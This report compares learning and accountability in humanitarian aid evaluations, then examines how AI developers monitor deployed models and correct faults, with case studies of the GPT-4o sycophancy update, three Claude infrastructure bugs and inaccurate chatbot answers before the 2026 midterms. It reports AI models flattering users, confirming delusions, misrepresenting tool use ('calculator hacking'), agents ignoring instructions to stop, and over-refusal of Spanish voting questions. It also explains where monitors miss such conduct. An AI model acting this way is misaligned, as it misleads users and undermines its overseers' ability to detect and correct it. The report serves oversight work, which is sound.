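Many agencies want evaluations to help their staff learn and to show funders how well the agency has performed. The argument for separating these purposes is that people talk less freely when they expect to be judged. Evaluators told Sandison that staff would agree with a criticism in conversation but become defensive when they saw it in writing. At an ALNAP workshop in 2011, experienced evaluators said that a strong emphasis on upward accountability made staff less willing to engage with an evaluation, both while it was under way and afterwards.

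One evaluator quoted by Hallam and Bonino found the short report written at the end of a mission more useful than the final version. The country team received it quickly, and it could be blunt because it would not become public. It also produced more debate. RTE teams, too, report before they leave, and could benefit in the same way by keeping that first report private.

Publicity can also distract an agency from the findings. Finland's foreign ministry complained about the time it had spent dealing with public outcries over evaluations. Sandison concludes that agencies facing published criticism tend to protect their reputations rather than carry out the recommendations.

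One explanation is that agencies change little without outside pressure. The joint evaluation of the response to the 2004 tsunami called the lack of such pressure a critical reason why performance had improved so little in ten years. UNHCR changed its programme in Afghanistan partly because donors had pressed it after an evaluation of its work in Kosovo. Public shock and donor pressure also gave the Rwanda evaluation some of its influence. Pressure has limits, though, since agencies still avoided that evaluation's more radical proposals for accrediting and regulating non-governmental organisations.

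Some of the people Sandison interviewed wanted two separate exercises. For accountability, auditors would measure performance against agreed standards, and staff would have to cooperate. For learning, the agency would organise discussions around the needs of its field staff, perhaps without a written report. The agency would at least be honest about the purpose of each exercise, but it would spend more, and the auditors might miss the problem at the bridge if the standards covered only the number of tents.

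Others think the conflict between accountability and learning is exaggerated, and some evaluators argue that people learn properly only when they have to answer for their work. Denmark's aid agency concluded that damaging headlines came largely from attempts to hide bad news, so it began to publish more evaluations and hold press conferences about them.

Nobody seems to have compared similar published and unpublished evaluations, so the evidence is mostly experience and opinion. A reasonable compromise would be to keep interviews and early discussions private, publish the main findings, and some months later publish what managers did about them. This would protect a driver who criticises a manager, but it would not reassure an agency that is afraid of losing its funding. If donors asked mainly about the managers' response, however, the agency would have more to gain from correcting a problem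 than from hiding it.

### What has improved since 2006

By 2013 formal management responses had become common, according to Hallam and Bonino. FAO had one of the stronger systems. Its managers told the governing body which findings they accepted and what they planned to do, and after major evaluations they had to report two years later on what they had done. Two years would be much too long for an RTE, but managers have more reason to act if they know they will have to report on the results.

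Groupe URD, a French research and evaluation organisation, went further by sending evaluators back to the same project three or four times over two years. On the later visits, they checked what had happened to their earlier recommendations. They also learned which of their ideas had worked, but returning to the same project made them somewhat less independent.

Evaluators of the response to the 2010 floods in Pakistan found a way to get agreement faster. They held four half-day workshops in the provinces, each with 20 to 40 people from the government, aid agencies and the Red Cross movement, followed by a national workshop that included donors. They took the recommendations from one workshop to the next, and participants improved them and discussed who should do what and by when. This took the evaluators a full week, but agencies could start acting before the final report. Polastro, who was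 one of the evaluators, says in an account reproduced by Hallam and Bonino that the agencies later adopted most of the recommendations, but does not list the resulting changes. Still, the method addresses several of the problems that had weakened the Darfur evaluation.

Hallam and Bonino wanted to encourage evaluators and drew heavily on workshops and conversations with them. Their study is a good collection of ideas worth trying, but it doesn't show how many agencies had tried them or whether aid improved as a result. They found that evaluators were consulting aid recipients more often, but usually only for information and seldom about what to evaluate.

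Darcy and Dillon are less optimistic in *Missing the point?*, a later discussion paper for ALNAP. The number of documents added to ALNAP's library doubled between 2008 and 2018, but people in the sector still doubted the quality and usefulness of evaluations. In a sample of 120 evaluations, quality depended more on the agency and the type of evaluation than on the kind of crisis or the region. This is fairly good news, since agencies can change how they run evaluations.

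Darcy and Dillon also read 16 agencies' evaluation policies. Nearly all the agencies promised learning and accountability, but they rarely explained what either meant in practice and often left it unclear which decisions an evaluation should inform. Each year, Sida's evaluation unit collected about 100 ideas from other departments and chose 15. To test whether these evaluations would be used, it required the staff who had proposed them to list who would use the results and how. Sida dropped any evaluation with too few users.

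## What AI developers can see once a model is in use

In the hypothetical valley in Pakistan, the evaluators found the villages without tents by going there. An AI company can't visit millions of users, but it often has a full written record of their exchanges with the model, which its software can process within seconds. Its staff can therefore learn a lot about what the model writes, but much less about what happens to people afterwards.

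### What practitioners monitor and what they lack

In April and May 2025, Rao and colleagues at NIST held three online workshops on monitoring, with 33 specialists from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and a mixed group of 157. These figures add up to 216, although their study also gives a total of more than 250. They drew their six categories of monitoring from the workshop comments and a review of 87 papers. The table gives a hypothetical question about a chatbot for each category.

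| Category | What a developer might ask |
| --- | --- |
| Functionality | Are the answers to tax questions as accurate as last month? |
| Operational | How often does the service fail, and how long do users wait? |
| Human factors | Can users tell when the chatbot is guessing? |
| Security | How many people have got it to write malware? |
| Compliance | Does the service meet the rules in each country where people use it? |
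| Large-scale impacts | Do people who use it for company become lonelier? |

Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, which could mean that researchers have neglected the subject.

The study's main finding is that practitioners have no trusted standards for monitoring and often don't know what to measure. They have not decided how large a change in the figures should start a review, so they lack the triggers that some aid agencies have. Developers and the businesses that build on their models each hold part of the information and have little incentive to share it. One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

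Rao and colleagues worked from notes of the meetings and from papers published by June 2025. Their study is a good guide to what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how common each difficulty is. Developers have also changed their systems since then.

### Automated classifiers

A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as messages that ask for help with malware and messages that don't. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company runs several classifiers at once on conversations with its model, Claude. Each is a version of Claude that checks for one kind of rule violation. When a classifier flags a possible violation, the system can add instructions that change how Claude responds or, in a few cases, stop the response. Anthropic also investigates patterns of violations and may warn users or close their accounts.

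OpenAI uses similar programs, called graders. Williams and colleagues report that the graders found harassment in 63.4 of every 100,000 sampled GPT-5.4 replies, compared with 56.0 for GPT-5.2. A company can use rates like these to compare models, which it can't do with a list of separate alarms.

But a classifier only detects behavior that somebody has thought to define. In the "calculator hacking" that appeared with GPT-5.1, the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Probably nobody would have written a classifier for that in advance.

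Classifiers also make mistakes, and when harmful conversations are rare, most alarms can be false. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) tested SHIELD, a system that supervises companion chatbots, on 498 conversations. SHIELD dealt successfully with 38 of the 64 concerning conversations, or 59%, and wrongly flagged 5% of the appropriate ones. More than half of its alarms in this test were right. If it checked a million conversations and only one in 1,000 was concerning, it would catch about 590 of the 1,000 concerning conversations and wrongly flag about 51,000 others, so only about one alarm in 87 would be right. A developer can adjust a classifier to raise fewer false alarms, but it will then miss more harmful conversations.

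Problems that emerge gradually are probably harder still to detect. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) compared the replies of six models with the standards of professional support workers. When users gave several signs of distress together, GPT-5.5 and three other models met the standards in 26–59% of conversations. When similar signs were scattered through ordinary talk about work or study, the same four models did so in only 3–6%. Two Claude models met the standards in 59–87% of the conversations with scattered signs. The paper tested chatbots, but many classifiers are also language models and may have the same weakness.

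A company would normally check how often its classifiers flag conversations correctly by having staff read a sample of the flagged ones. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) points out that this exposes private conversations to reviewers, and suggests testing classifiers on artificial conversations and outside datasets instead. But a classifier's estimated probabilities may be accurate on the test data and still be wrong on real traffic. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* also warns that signs of risk in a conversation are not evidence that the user came to harm.

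### Summaries of how people use the model

*Clio* (2024) presents a tool that lets Anthropic study usage without staff reading individual conversations. Software summarises the conversations and groups similar ones, and staff read descriptions of the groups. They don't have to know in advance what they are looking for, so the tool complements classifiers. Anthropic has used it to discover coordinated misuse in which no single conversation looked suspicious, to watch for surprises after launching new features, and to find classifiers that raised too many or too few alarms. It also shows harmless patterns. For example, conversations in Japanese and Chinese are more likely to be about care for the elderly.

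For some riskier uses, such as letting Claude operate a computer, Anthropic also uses hierarchical summarisation. A model summarises each exchange, then looks through the summaries for signs that an account is doing something harmful. One request for a political comment looks innocent, but a thousand from the same account may be part of a propaganda campaign. Only Anthropic's safeguards team may use this method, because it flags individual users' interactions.

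*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could lead users to believe false things, hand their moral judgments to the AI, or act against their own values. The most common severe risk, that of forming false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In some groups of conversations, Claude had confirmed users' elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it had written romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word.

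Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because the conversations rarely show what a user did next. In some, though, users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

Summaries leave out detail, and a small problem could easily go unnoticed in a large group of ordinary conversations. Clio's developers acknowledge, in a passage that Rao and colleagues quote, that it can't definitively establish what a user intended. Even a summary of many conversations can reveal who took part. *CanaryBench* (2026) gives the example of a summary that includes an email address next to the topic of side effects from anxiety medication. Anyone who knew the address would learn something about its owner's health. Developers can reduce this risk by removing more detail, but this makes the summaries less useful.

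### User complaints and performance data

Users can report a reply or rate it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This feedback takes few resources to collect and can reveal problems that nobody has built a classifier for. But one participant in the NIST workshop expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, and some people don't know they can report a problem.

More seriously, users may like a reply that is bad for them. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for the harms they studied received a thumbs-up more often than average. This makes sense, since someone whose delusion Claude has just confirmed has little reason to complain. A developer that relied on ratings would count such conversations as successes.

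Performance data from the computers that run the service show how long users wait, how often requests fail and whether the service is down. These figures arrive continuously and are fairly easy to interpret, although the records of a single task may be spread over many machines. The figures are little help in judging whether the answers are any good. Measuring that requires the right answers, which according to Rao and colleagues are often late, expensive or unavailable. Even when accuracy clearly falls, the model may be unchanged and users may have started to ask harder questions.

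### Business customers

Many people use a model through another company's product, such as a bank's help service, and the developer may see very little of these conversations. Some business customers have an agreement called zero data retention, under which the developer does not keep their prompts or the model's replies. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing safety checks for these customers examine each interaction separately. These checks can therefore miss an attacker who spreads an attack over many innocent-looking requests, or an AI agent that carries on after someone has told it to stop.

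In June 2026 Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period for organisations with zero data retention that wanted to use its most capable models, so that it could look for patterns across sessions and accounts. Many customers in regulated industries found this difficult to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out a compromise, due to start in autumn 2026. The customer can keep the records in its own cloud account, where Anthropic's software searches them for signs of serious misuse, such as cyberattacks, work on biological weapons or stolen passwords. The alerts go directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review the conversations.

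OpenAI was testing a similar system in August 2026. When the software finds a risk, the company learns the category and severity of the alert but does not see the conversation. OpenAI then decides whether to act against the account, and the customer can choose to share more.

These systems should catch some misuse that separate checks miss, and they protect records that a bank or hospital could not hand over. However, they leave most of the investigation to the customer. That works well if a thief is using the customer's password, but less well if the customer's own product is harming the public, because the people investigating would also have the most to lose. An insurance company's chatbot that gives bad advice would probably not set off this kind of alert.

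So the developer depends on business customers to report problems, and they can report only what they notice. The rates that Williams and colleagues published for ChatGPT are also incomplete. They exclude business accounts, requests from other companies' software, OpenAI's coding product, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who has not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. There are privacy or technical reasons for these exclusions, but people who upload medical records or refuse to share their data may well have different problems from other users. The tent agency's delivery lists had a similar fault, since they covered only the places its lorries had reached.

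### Outside researchers and incident databases

Outside researchers are freer than developers to criticise a model but have much less information. As OpenAI acknowledges, developers usually can't share private conversations, so the most informative evidence often stays inside the company. Outsiders can still test the public version of a model, and Anthropic runs a bug bounty, which rewards people for finding weaknesses in its defences.

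Researchers can also work with conversations that people have agreed to make public. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts for three models, using 100,000 conversations for each from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a rough check, but an independent researcher could do it without asking a company for its records. It would be less useful for AI agents that edit files and run programs, because the old chats include little of that work.

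Incident databases collect reports of harm, mostly from the news. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* compares two of them. In the AI Incident Database, contributors submit reports and human editors check them. It contained 1,460 incidents when the framework appeared in 2026. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort news stories, and had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The totals differ partly because the methods differ. The OECD's software processes the news in four-day windows, so it may record an old incident again when a newspaper returns to it months later.

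These databases can cover harm to people who never used the AI system involved, such as the victims of a fake video. But an incident is recorded only if somebody notices the harm, recognises that AI contributed to it and tells someone, and a journalist or contributor then takes it up. So a chatbot that shocks an American teenager has a good chance of being included, while there is almost no chance of including a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises certain districts in a country where few people speak English.

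### Why a count of incidents can mislead

The number of reports that a developer or database receives depends on three things:

Reports received = number of uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

Here is a hypothetical chatbot over three years:

| | First year | Second year | Third year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 100 million | 200 million | 200 million |
| Harms per million conversations | 10 | 5 | 10 |
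| Total harms | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of harms reported | 5% | 10% | 2% |
| Reports received | 50 | 100 | 40 |

In the second year the number of reports doubles, although each conversation is half as likely to cause harm. More people use the chatbot, and newspaper stories have taught them to report problems. The total number of harms stays the same, so the public is no better off. In the third year the company hides the report button in a menu, and reports fall by 60% even though the harm doubles.

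Something similar may have happened with chatbots and self-harm in the United States. A search of the OECD's monitor for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Most were duplicates or general articles. Removing them left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that Americans seeking support over self-harm or suicidal thoughts had about 4 million conversations with chatbots in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By these estimates, the number of bad conversations rose by two-thirds, while their share fell from 60% to 33%.

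The figures are very uncertain. They are based on the assumption that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT, for which OpenAI had published some data. OpenAI had also measured the quality of replies in deliberately challenging conversations, so the estimates of bad replies are probably too high for ordinary ones. The trend is more believable than the totals, but the framework gives only a 59% probability that use grew while the harm per conversation fell. It puts the probability that both got worse at 10% and treats the rest as too close to call.

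### How many conversations to check

Developers can avoid the problems of reporting by checking a random sample of conversations themselves. But serious failures may be rare, so the sample has to be large.

Suppose that a failure occurs in one conversation in 100,000. A randomly chosen conversation is free of it with a probability of 0.99999, and *n* conversations are all free of it with a probability of 0.99999 to the power *n*. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, the developer needs to bring this probability down to 5%:

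*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99999) ≈ 299,600

Dividing three by the failure rate gives a quick approximation. The result is 300,000 conversations here, and three million for a failure that occurs once in a million conversations.

This assumes that the check never misses a case. If it caught only 59% of them, as SHIELD did, the developer would need about 500,000 conversations. One person reading 300,000 conversations at two minutes each would need 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Software therefore has to do most of the reading, and it makes the errors described above.

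Like the evaluators with their small samples in the valley, a developer who sees the failure once can't tell much about how common it is. One case in 300,000 conversations is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 12 million to one in 54,000 (a 95% confidence interval). If the developer finds no cases, the rate could still be as high as one in 100,000, which would mean 1,000 failures a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations.

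Williams and colleagues did a stricter version of this calculation for GPT-5.4. They checked about 700,000 items from real use for new kinds of misbehaviour. If a single case were enough, this sample would probably reveal anything that happened more often than once in about 230,000. But they assumed that their software would only be sure to notice a new problem that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new problems at once. With these assumptions, they could only expect to find problems that occurred more often than about once in 35,000. They found none. Williams and colleagues are open about the limits of this approach, and note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would be unlikely to turn up among a million. (The chance is about 10%.)

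A developer can improve its odds of finding failures by checking more of the conversations where they are likely, then correcting its estimate of how often failures occur to account for the uneven sampling. This requires some idea of where failures are likely, so it is sensible to keep a random sample as well.

### People and models out of sight

Harm to people who are not users is hard to see in any of the developer's own data. In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, Claude described someone in the user's life as "toxic" or "abusive" and advised the user what to do about the relationship. Claude had only the user's account, and the other person had no way to rate the response. Fraud victims can't give feedback either. A swindler who has used a chatbot to write a convincing letter has no reason to report a problem, and the conversation may look like ordinary business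 correspondence. Developers can learn something from outside sources, and Anthropic watches social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums for signs of misuse. But victims are more likely to appear in police records or surveys.

Sharma and colleagues could not track harm that builds up slowly, because privacy rules limited them to single conversations and kept them from following one person over several months. They think small distortions may add up as people act on false beliefs and then live with the results. A conversation that looks fine on its own may be the two-hundredth in which someone has asked Claude what to say to a friend. To study this properly, researchers would have to follow the same people for a long time, with their consent.

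Developers see least when people download a model. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with suitable computers can then run it privately. The developer receives no conversations, ratings or performance data from these copies. People can also train a copy further and use it to produce material such as images of child abuse. As a workshop participant told Rao and colleagues, such models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The developer can monitor the version it runs itself, but people who want to hide what they are doing have good reason to avoid it.

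### What is left for an evaluation

Some questions would remain even if a developer could see every conversation. OpenAI's graders track a category called "emotional reliance", which Williams and colleagues report at 12.6 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 and 32.1 with GPT-5.4, about two and a half times as high. This monitoring is useful, and the increase is clear enough to deserve attention.

The figures don't explain the increase. The model may have started to encourage reliance more often, more lonely people may have started to use it, or OpenAI may have changed something else during the same months. Sharma and colleagues had the same difficulty when worrying conversations became more common in users' feedback during 2025. The increase came at about the time Anthropic released new models, but the mix of people giving feedback could also have changed. An evaluator could narrow down the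 possible causes by giving the earlier and later models the same conversations and asking staff what else had changed.

The figures also don't show whether users are worse off. Some may be neglecting their friends, while others may have nobody else to talk to at three in the morning. An evaluator could interview users who agree to take part and ask support workers to judge the model's replies. Their answers might lead the company to change the model, or might show that the graders define reliance wrongly and that the model should sometimes do more of what the graders flag.

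## From a warning sign to a corrected AI system

OpenAI's graders showed that emotional reliance had more than doubled between two models, but a figure like this does nothing for users until somebody corrects the system. Four delays come first:

- detecting, the time until someone at the company recognises that something is wrong;
- diagnosing, the time until staff understand the fault well enough to choose a remedy;
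- deciding, the time until someone with the authority orders the remedy;
- fixing, the time until the remedy reaches everyone who needs it.

The hypothetical tent agency had all four: someone had to notice the villages without tents, someone had to find out why lorries didn't reach them, the logistics manager had to agree to hire mules, and the mules had to carry the tents up the hill.

For an AI model, a simple formula gives the rough exposure, meaning the number of times people meet the fault:

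Exposure ≈ affected uses per day × total delay in days

Suppose that a chatbot handles 50 million conversations a day. After an update, it tells people in one conversation out of 1,000 that they can safely take two medicines together when they can't. That makes 50,000 bad conversations a day. The company takes four days to notice, three to find the cause, one to decide and two to put things right:

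50,000 × (4 + 3 + 1 + 2) = 500,000

Shortening any stage by a day prevents 50,000 bad conversations, so waiting a day for a manager's approval does as much harm as noticing the fault a day late.

The delays don't have to come in this order, because a company can limit a fault before it understands it. Suppose the company has the chatbot refer all questions about combining medicines to a pharmacist as soon as it notices the problem, and this prevents 80% of the bad answers. The first four days still produce 200,000 bad conversations, but the other six add only 60,000. The total falls from 500,000 to 260,000, even though the company finds the cause no sooner.

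If the company acts this early on a false alarm, it will have made the chatbot less useful for nothing, and staff may take the next alarm less seriously.

### Six remedies

The pharmacist instruction is the quickest of several remedies. The table applies them to the same fault.

| Remedy | What the company does | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed instructions | Adds a line about pharmacists to the system prompt | The model may not always follow it, and the fault is still there |
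| Filter | Runs a second program that blocks replies about the two medicines | It also blocks some correct replies |
| Rollback | Puts the previous version back | Users lose whatever the update improved |
| Retraining | Trains the model to answer correctly and releases a new version | It is slow, and the new version may have new faults |
| Withdrawal | Takes the model or feature out of service | People who used it safely lose it too |
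| Pause | Stops access, testing or further training while staff investigate | It repairs nothing by itself |

A company can combine these fixes, for example by changing the instructions tonight, rolling back tomorrow and retraining over the following weeks. Rollback is attractive because it requires almost no diagnosis. If the trouble started with Thursday's update, Wednesday's version probably won't have it, whatever the cause.

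But rollback helps only with a fault that an update introduced. If a chatbot gives last year's deadline for registering to vote, an older version will be no better and may be worse. None of the six will work on copies of a model that people have downloaded and run themselves.

### Releasing a change in stages

A company can also reduce exposure in advance through staged release, which means giving a change to a few users first and extending it to the rest only if the first group has no trouble. In the example above, a release to 1% of users would cause 500 bad conversations a day instead of 50,000, or 5,000 over a ten-day delay.

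This assumes that the company notices the fault just as quickly, which depends on how it looks for faults. Staged release is very effective against faults that someone is looking for, but much less effective against others. If complaints alerted the company at full scale only after 200,000 bad conversations, the small release would take 400 days to produce as many, and the company would have extended the update to everyone long before then. If the company instead has software that checks random conversations for dangerous medical advice, checking about 3,000 gives it a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. The small release supplies 500,000 conversations a day, so the company could find the fault on the first day.

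The first stage of a release can be limited to the company's own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods, whose persistence also gave it more chances to do things that nobody wanted. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had missed, so it paused access and used the failures to build new tests. The public was never exposed to these failures, but employees are an unusual group of users, and their use is unlikely to reveal how a model treats a lonely teenager.

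### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the new version confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by having the model write replies, scoring them on several measures and adjusting the model towards replies that score well. This update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the influence of the main measure, which had been limiting sycophancy.

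The update then went through four kinds of review before release:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness looked good.
- Safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Experienced staff who talked to the model had mixed views, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

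None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Some of the expert testers were more worried about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy.

OpenAI launched despite the testers' unease because the figures were good, and later described the launch as "the wrong call".

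The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn better ratings. If people give flattering answers better ratings, as the later study of Claude's users also suggests, this bias would affect both the training and the trial. The testers' impressions were vaguer but did not depend on the ratings.

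| Date in 2025 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of watching usage and feedback, staff are sure that something is wrong. Late that night they change the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback |
| About Tuesday 29 April | The rollback is complete |
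| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

About five days passed between the start of the release and the end of the rollback. Detecting the problem took the longest, about three days. OpenAI decided to act the same day it detected the problem, and the changed instructions reduced much of the harm within hours. The rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Diagnosis hardly delayed the remedy, since OpenAI was still working out the causes after it had restored the old version.

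Five days is quick, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's detailed account doesn't estimate how many of them received a sycophantic reply or describe what they did afterwards.

The dates also make the company look faster than it was, because they leave out the testers' warning. Counted from that warning, the longest delay was in deciding. OpenAI had a sign of the problem before the full release reached the public, but it needed several days of public use to be convinced. The testers could raise doubts, but the power to stop the launch lay with the company, whose account doesn't name the people who made the decision.

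OpenAI changed its rules accordingly. Problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch as safety problems do, and the company promised to block launches on the strength of indirect measures or testers' impressions even when the user trials look good. It also said it would:

- test for sycophancy before each release;
- give more weight to staff who try the model by hand;
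- sometimes let volunteers try an update first and comment on it;
- announce even minor updates, with their known limitations.

The last of these corrects a separate mistake. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Users who suddenly got a lot of praise from ChatGPT had no easy way to tell that a new version was responsible.

The rule about testers' impressions is the most important and the hardest to apply. Experienced testers will probably find something slightly off in many good updates, and a company that stopped for every remark would release very little. The rule doesn't specify how strong an impression has to be, but a team can often check a specific worry quickly. Testers who felt the model was too agreeable could have given both versions a hundred bad business plans and counted how many each praised.

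### Three faults in Claude

A case at Anthropic a few months later took longer to resolve. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), this first looked like normal variation in a model's performance.

The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes three faults in the systems that run Claude. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. The same model was running badly on some of the computers, and Anthropic had not released a worse one.

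In *Anthropic status*, the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced Anthropic's dates for two of the faults. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and its impact grew from 29 August. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic had also reported a problem with its larger Opus models that lasted only 56.5 hours.

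Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company opened an investigation in early September. On 12 September it reported that it had identified the root causes and put remedies in place, and on 17 September it declared the incident over and published a post-mortem on the causes and remedies. Anthropic made progress within days of starting to investigate, so the longest delay was the roughly four weeks between the start of the first fault and the investigation.

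Users had been complaining during much of that time, but the company had trouble telling whether the complaints pointed to a real problem. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the delay to Anthropic's evaluations, which did not pick up the decline users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model that writes a faulty line of code and then corrects it still passes the test, even if the mistake frustrated the user.

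A fault that affects few requests is also hard to see in a test score. Suppose that Claude normally answers 80% of a test's questions correctly, and that a fault cuts this to 40% for one request in 100. The overall score drops from 80% to 79.6%. With 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points, three times as much as the fault. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, engineers would need to compare roughly 160,000 answers from before the fault with 160,000 from after it. (The figures are hypothetical, but any small fault causes this difficulty.)

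Privacy was the other obstacle. Anthropic restricts its engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users have not sent in as feedback. This is a good rule, but it often kept engineers from seeing the conversations that had gone wrong. An engineer can learn very little from a complaint like "Claude has got stupid this week" without an example. A company can reduce this problem without weakening the rule by making it easy for users to attach the conversation to their complaint.

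The faults also made each other harder to diagnose. Between 26 August and 4 September, a bad answer from Sonnet 4 could have come from either of two faults, while complaints about Haiku were evidence of only one of them. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, which makes this kind of confusion more likely. An engineer who expected a single cause would have found none that explained all the complaints.

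The exposure formula also needs care here, because the number of affected requests changed over time. If the daily number rose fivefold on 29 August, the fault affected more requests in its last seven days than in the 24 days before them. Finding it in the early weeks, when few people noticed anything, would have prevented the most harm.

Only Anthropic could repair the faults, though users could complain or switch to another company's model. Some suspected that Anthropic was quietly serving them a worse Claude to save money. In its post-mortem, Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't check this denial directly, but the detailed technical explanation makes it more believable.

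### Wrong answers before an election

The developers of GPT-4o and Claude found the models' faults with help from their own users. Before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, outsiders tested chatbots while people were relying on them for a decision they had to make by that date.

A nonprofit commissioned the largest of these tests from the firm Dewey Digital, which asked seven AI services common questions about candidates and voting. The firm took the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) published the interim results on 26 October in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. By then the firm had collected 151,872 answers on 63 closely fought races.

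In the October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or factually wrong, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. On voting questions, Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten.

Other groups had published similar warnings. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (ISD, 2026), published in September by a research group that studies disinformation, found that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and that 12% could mislead voters. Two answers from the chatbot Muse Spark wrongly put the election on 4 November. The States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. The three tests used different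 questions and standards, so they don't show whether the chatbots were improving, but the problem was common in all three.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), dated 14 October, reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations in its consumer app concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% broke its rules on election integrity. These figures describe what people asked for and don't show how often Claude's answers were right.

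A rough calculation suggests why accuracy deserved as much attention as misuse. In every million US conversations, about 5,100 would concern elections or voting and 20 would break the rules. If a tenth of the 5,100 asked about voting procedures, and Claude got a third of those wrong, 170 people would receive a wrong or outdated answer, more than eight times the number of rule-breaking requests. The one-tenth share is a guess, and the nonprofit's one-third error rate may not apply to the questions people ask Claude.

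NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reported two companies' replies to the nonprofit's test. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test had used the developer interface instead of the public one. The nonprofit answered that it had got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

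Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, since a test should examine what voters see. But anyone could settle it in a day or two by putting the same questions to the public version and publishing the answers. If the nonprofit's second set of results is sound, the objection explains little of the error rate. Microsoft's reply is more useful to voters, although "improved" could mean one wrong answer in five or one in a hundred.

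The delays are harder to measure here because nobody has published when each fault began or ended. For Claude, the longest publicly known delay is in diagnosis, because Anthropic and the nonprofit were still disagreeing about whether the test had found a real fault in the product. NPR's article appeared in November, no earlier than two days before the election. Even the report of 26 October left only eight days, and by then many states had closed voter registration. A correction in mid-November would have been almost useless to these voters.

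Only the companies could act on the findings, which the nonprofit published in the hope that someone would respond. One of the quickest remedies is to instruct the model to send every question about deadlines to the state's official website, which a developer can do without knowing why the model gets a deadline wrong. But a model can also be too cautious. In the same test, 32% of Spanish questions about voting produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A Spanish speaker who gets no answer hasn't been misled, but may still not find out where to vote.

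### Pausing a research model

In September 2026 OpenAI halted work on its most capable models because of a fault in a research model that the public could not use. The case shows how a company decides to stop work and when to resume it, although, unlike the other cases, it is not an example of correcting a product.

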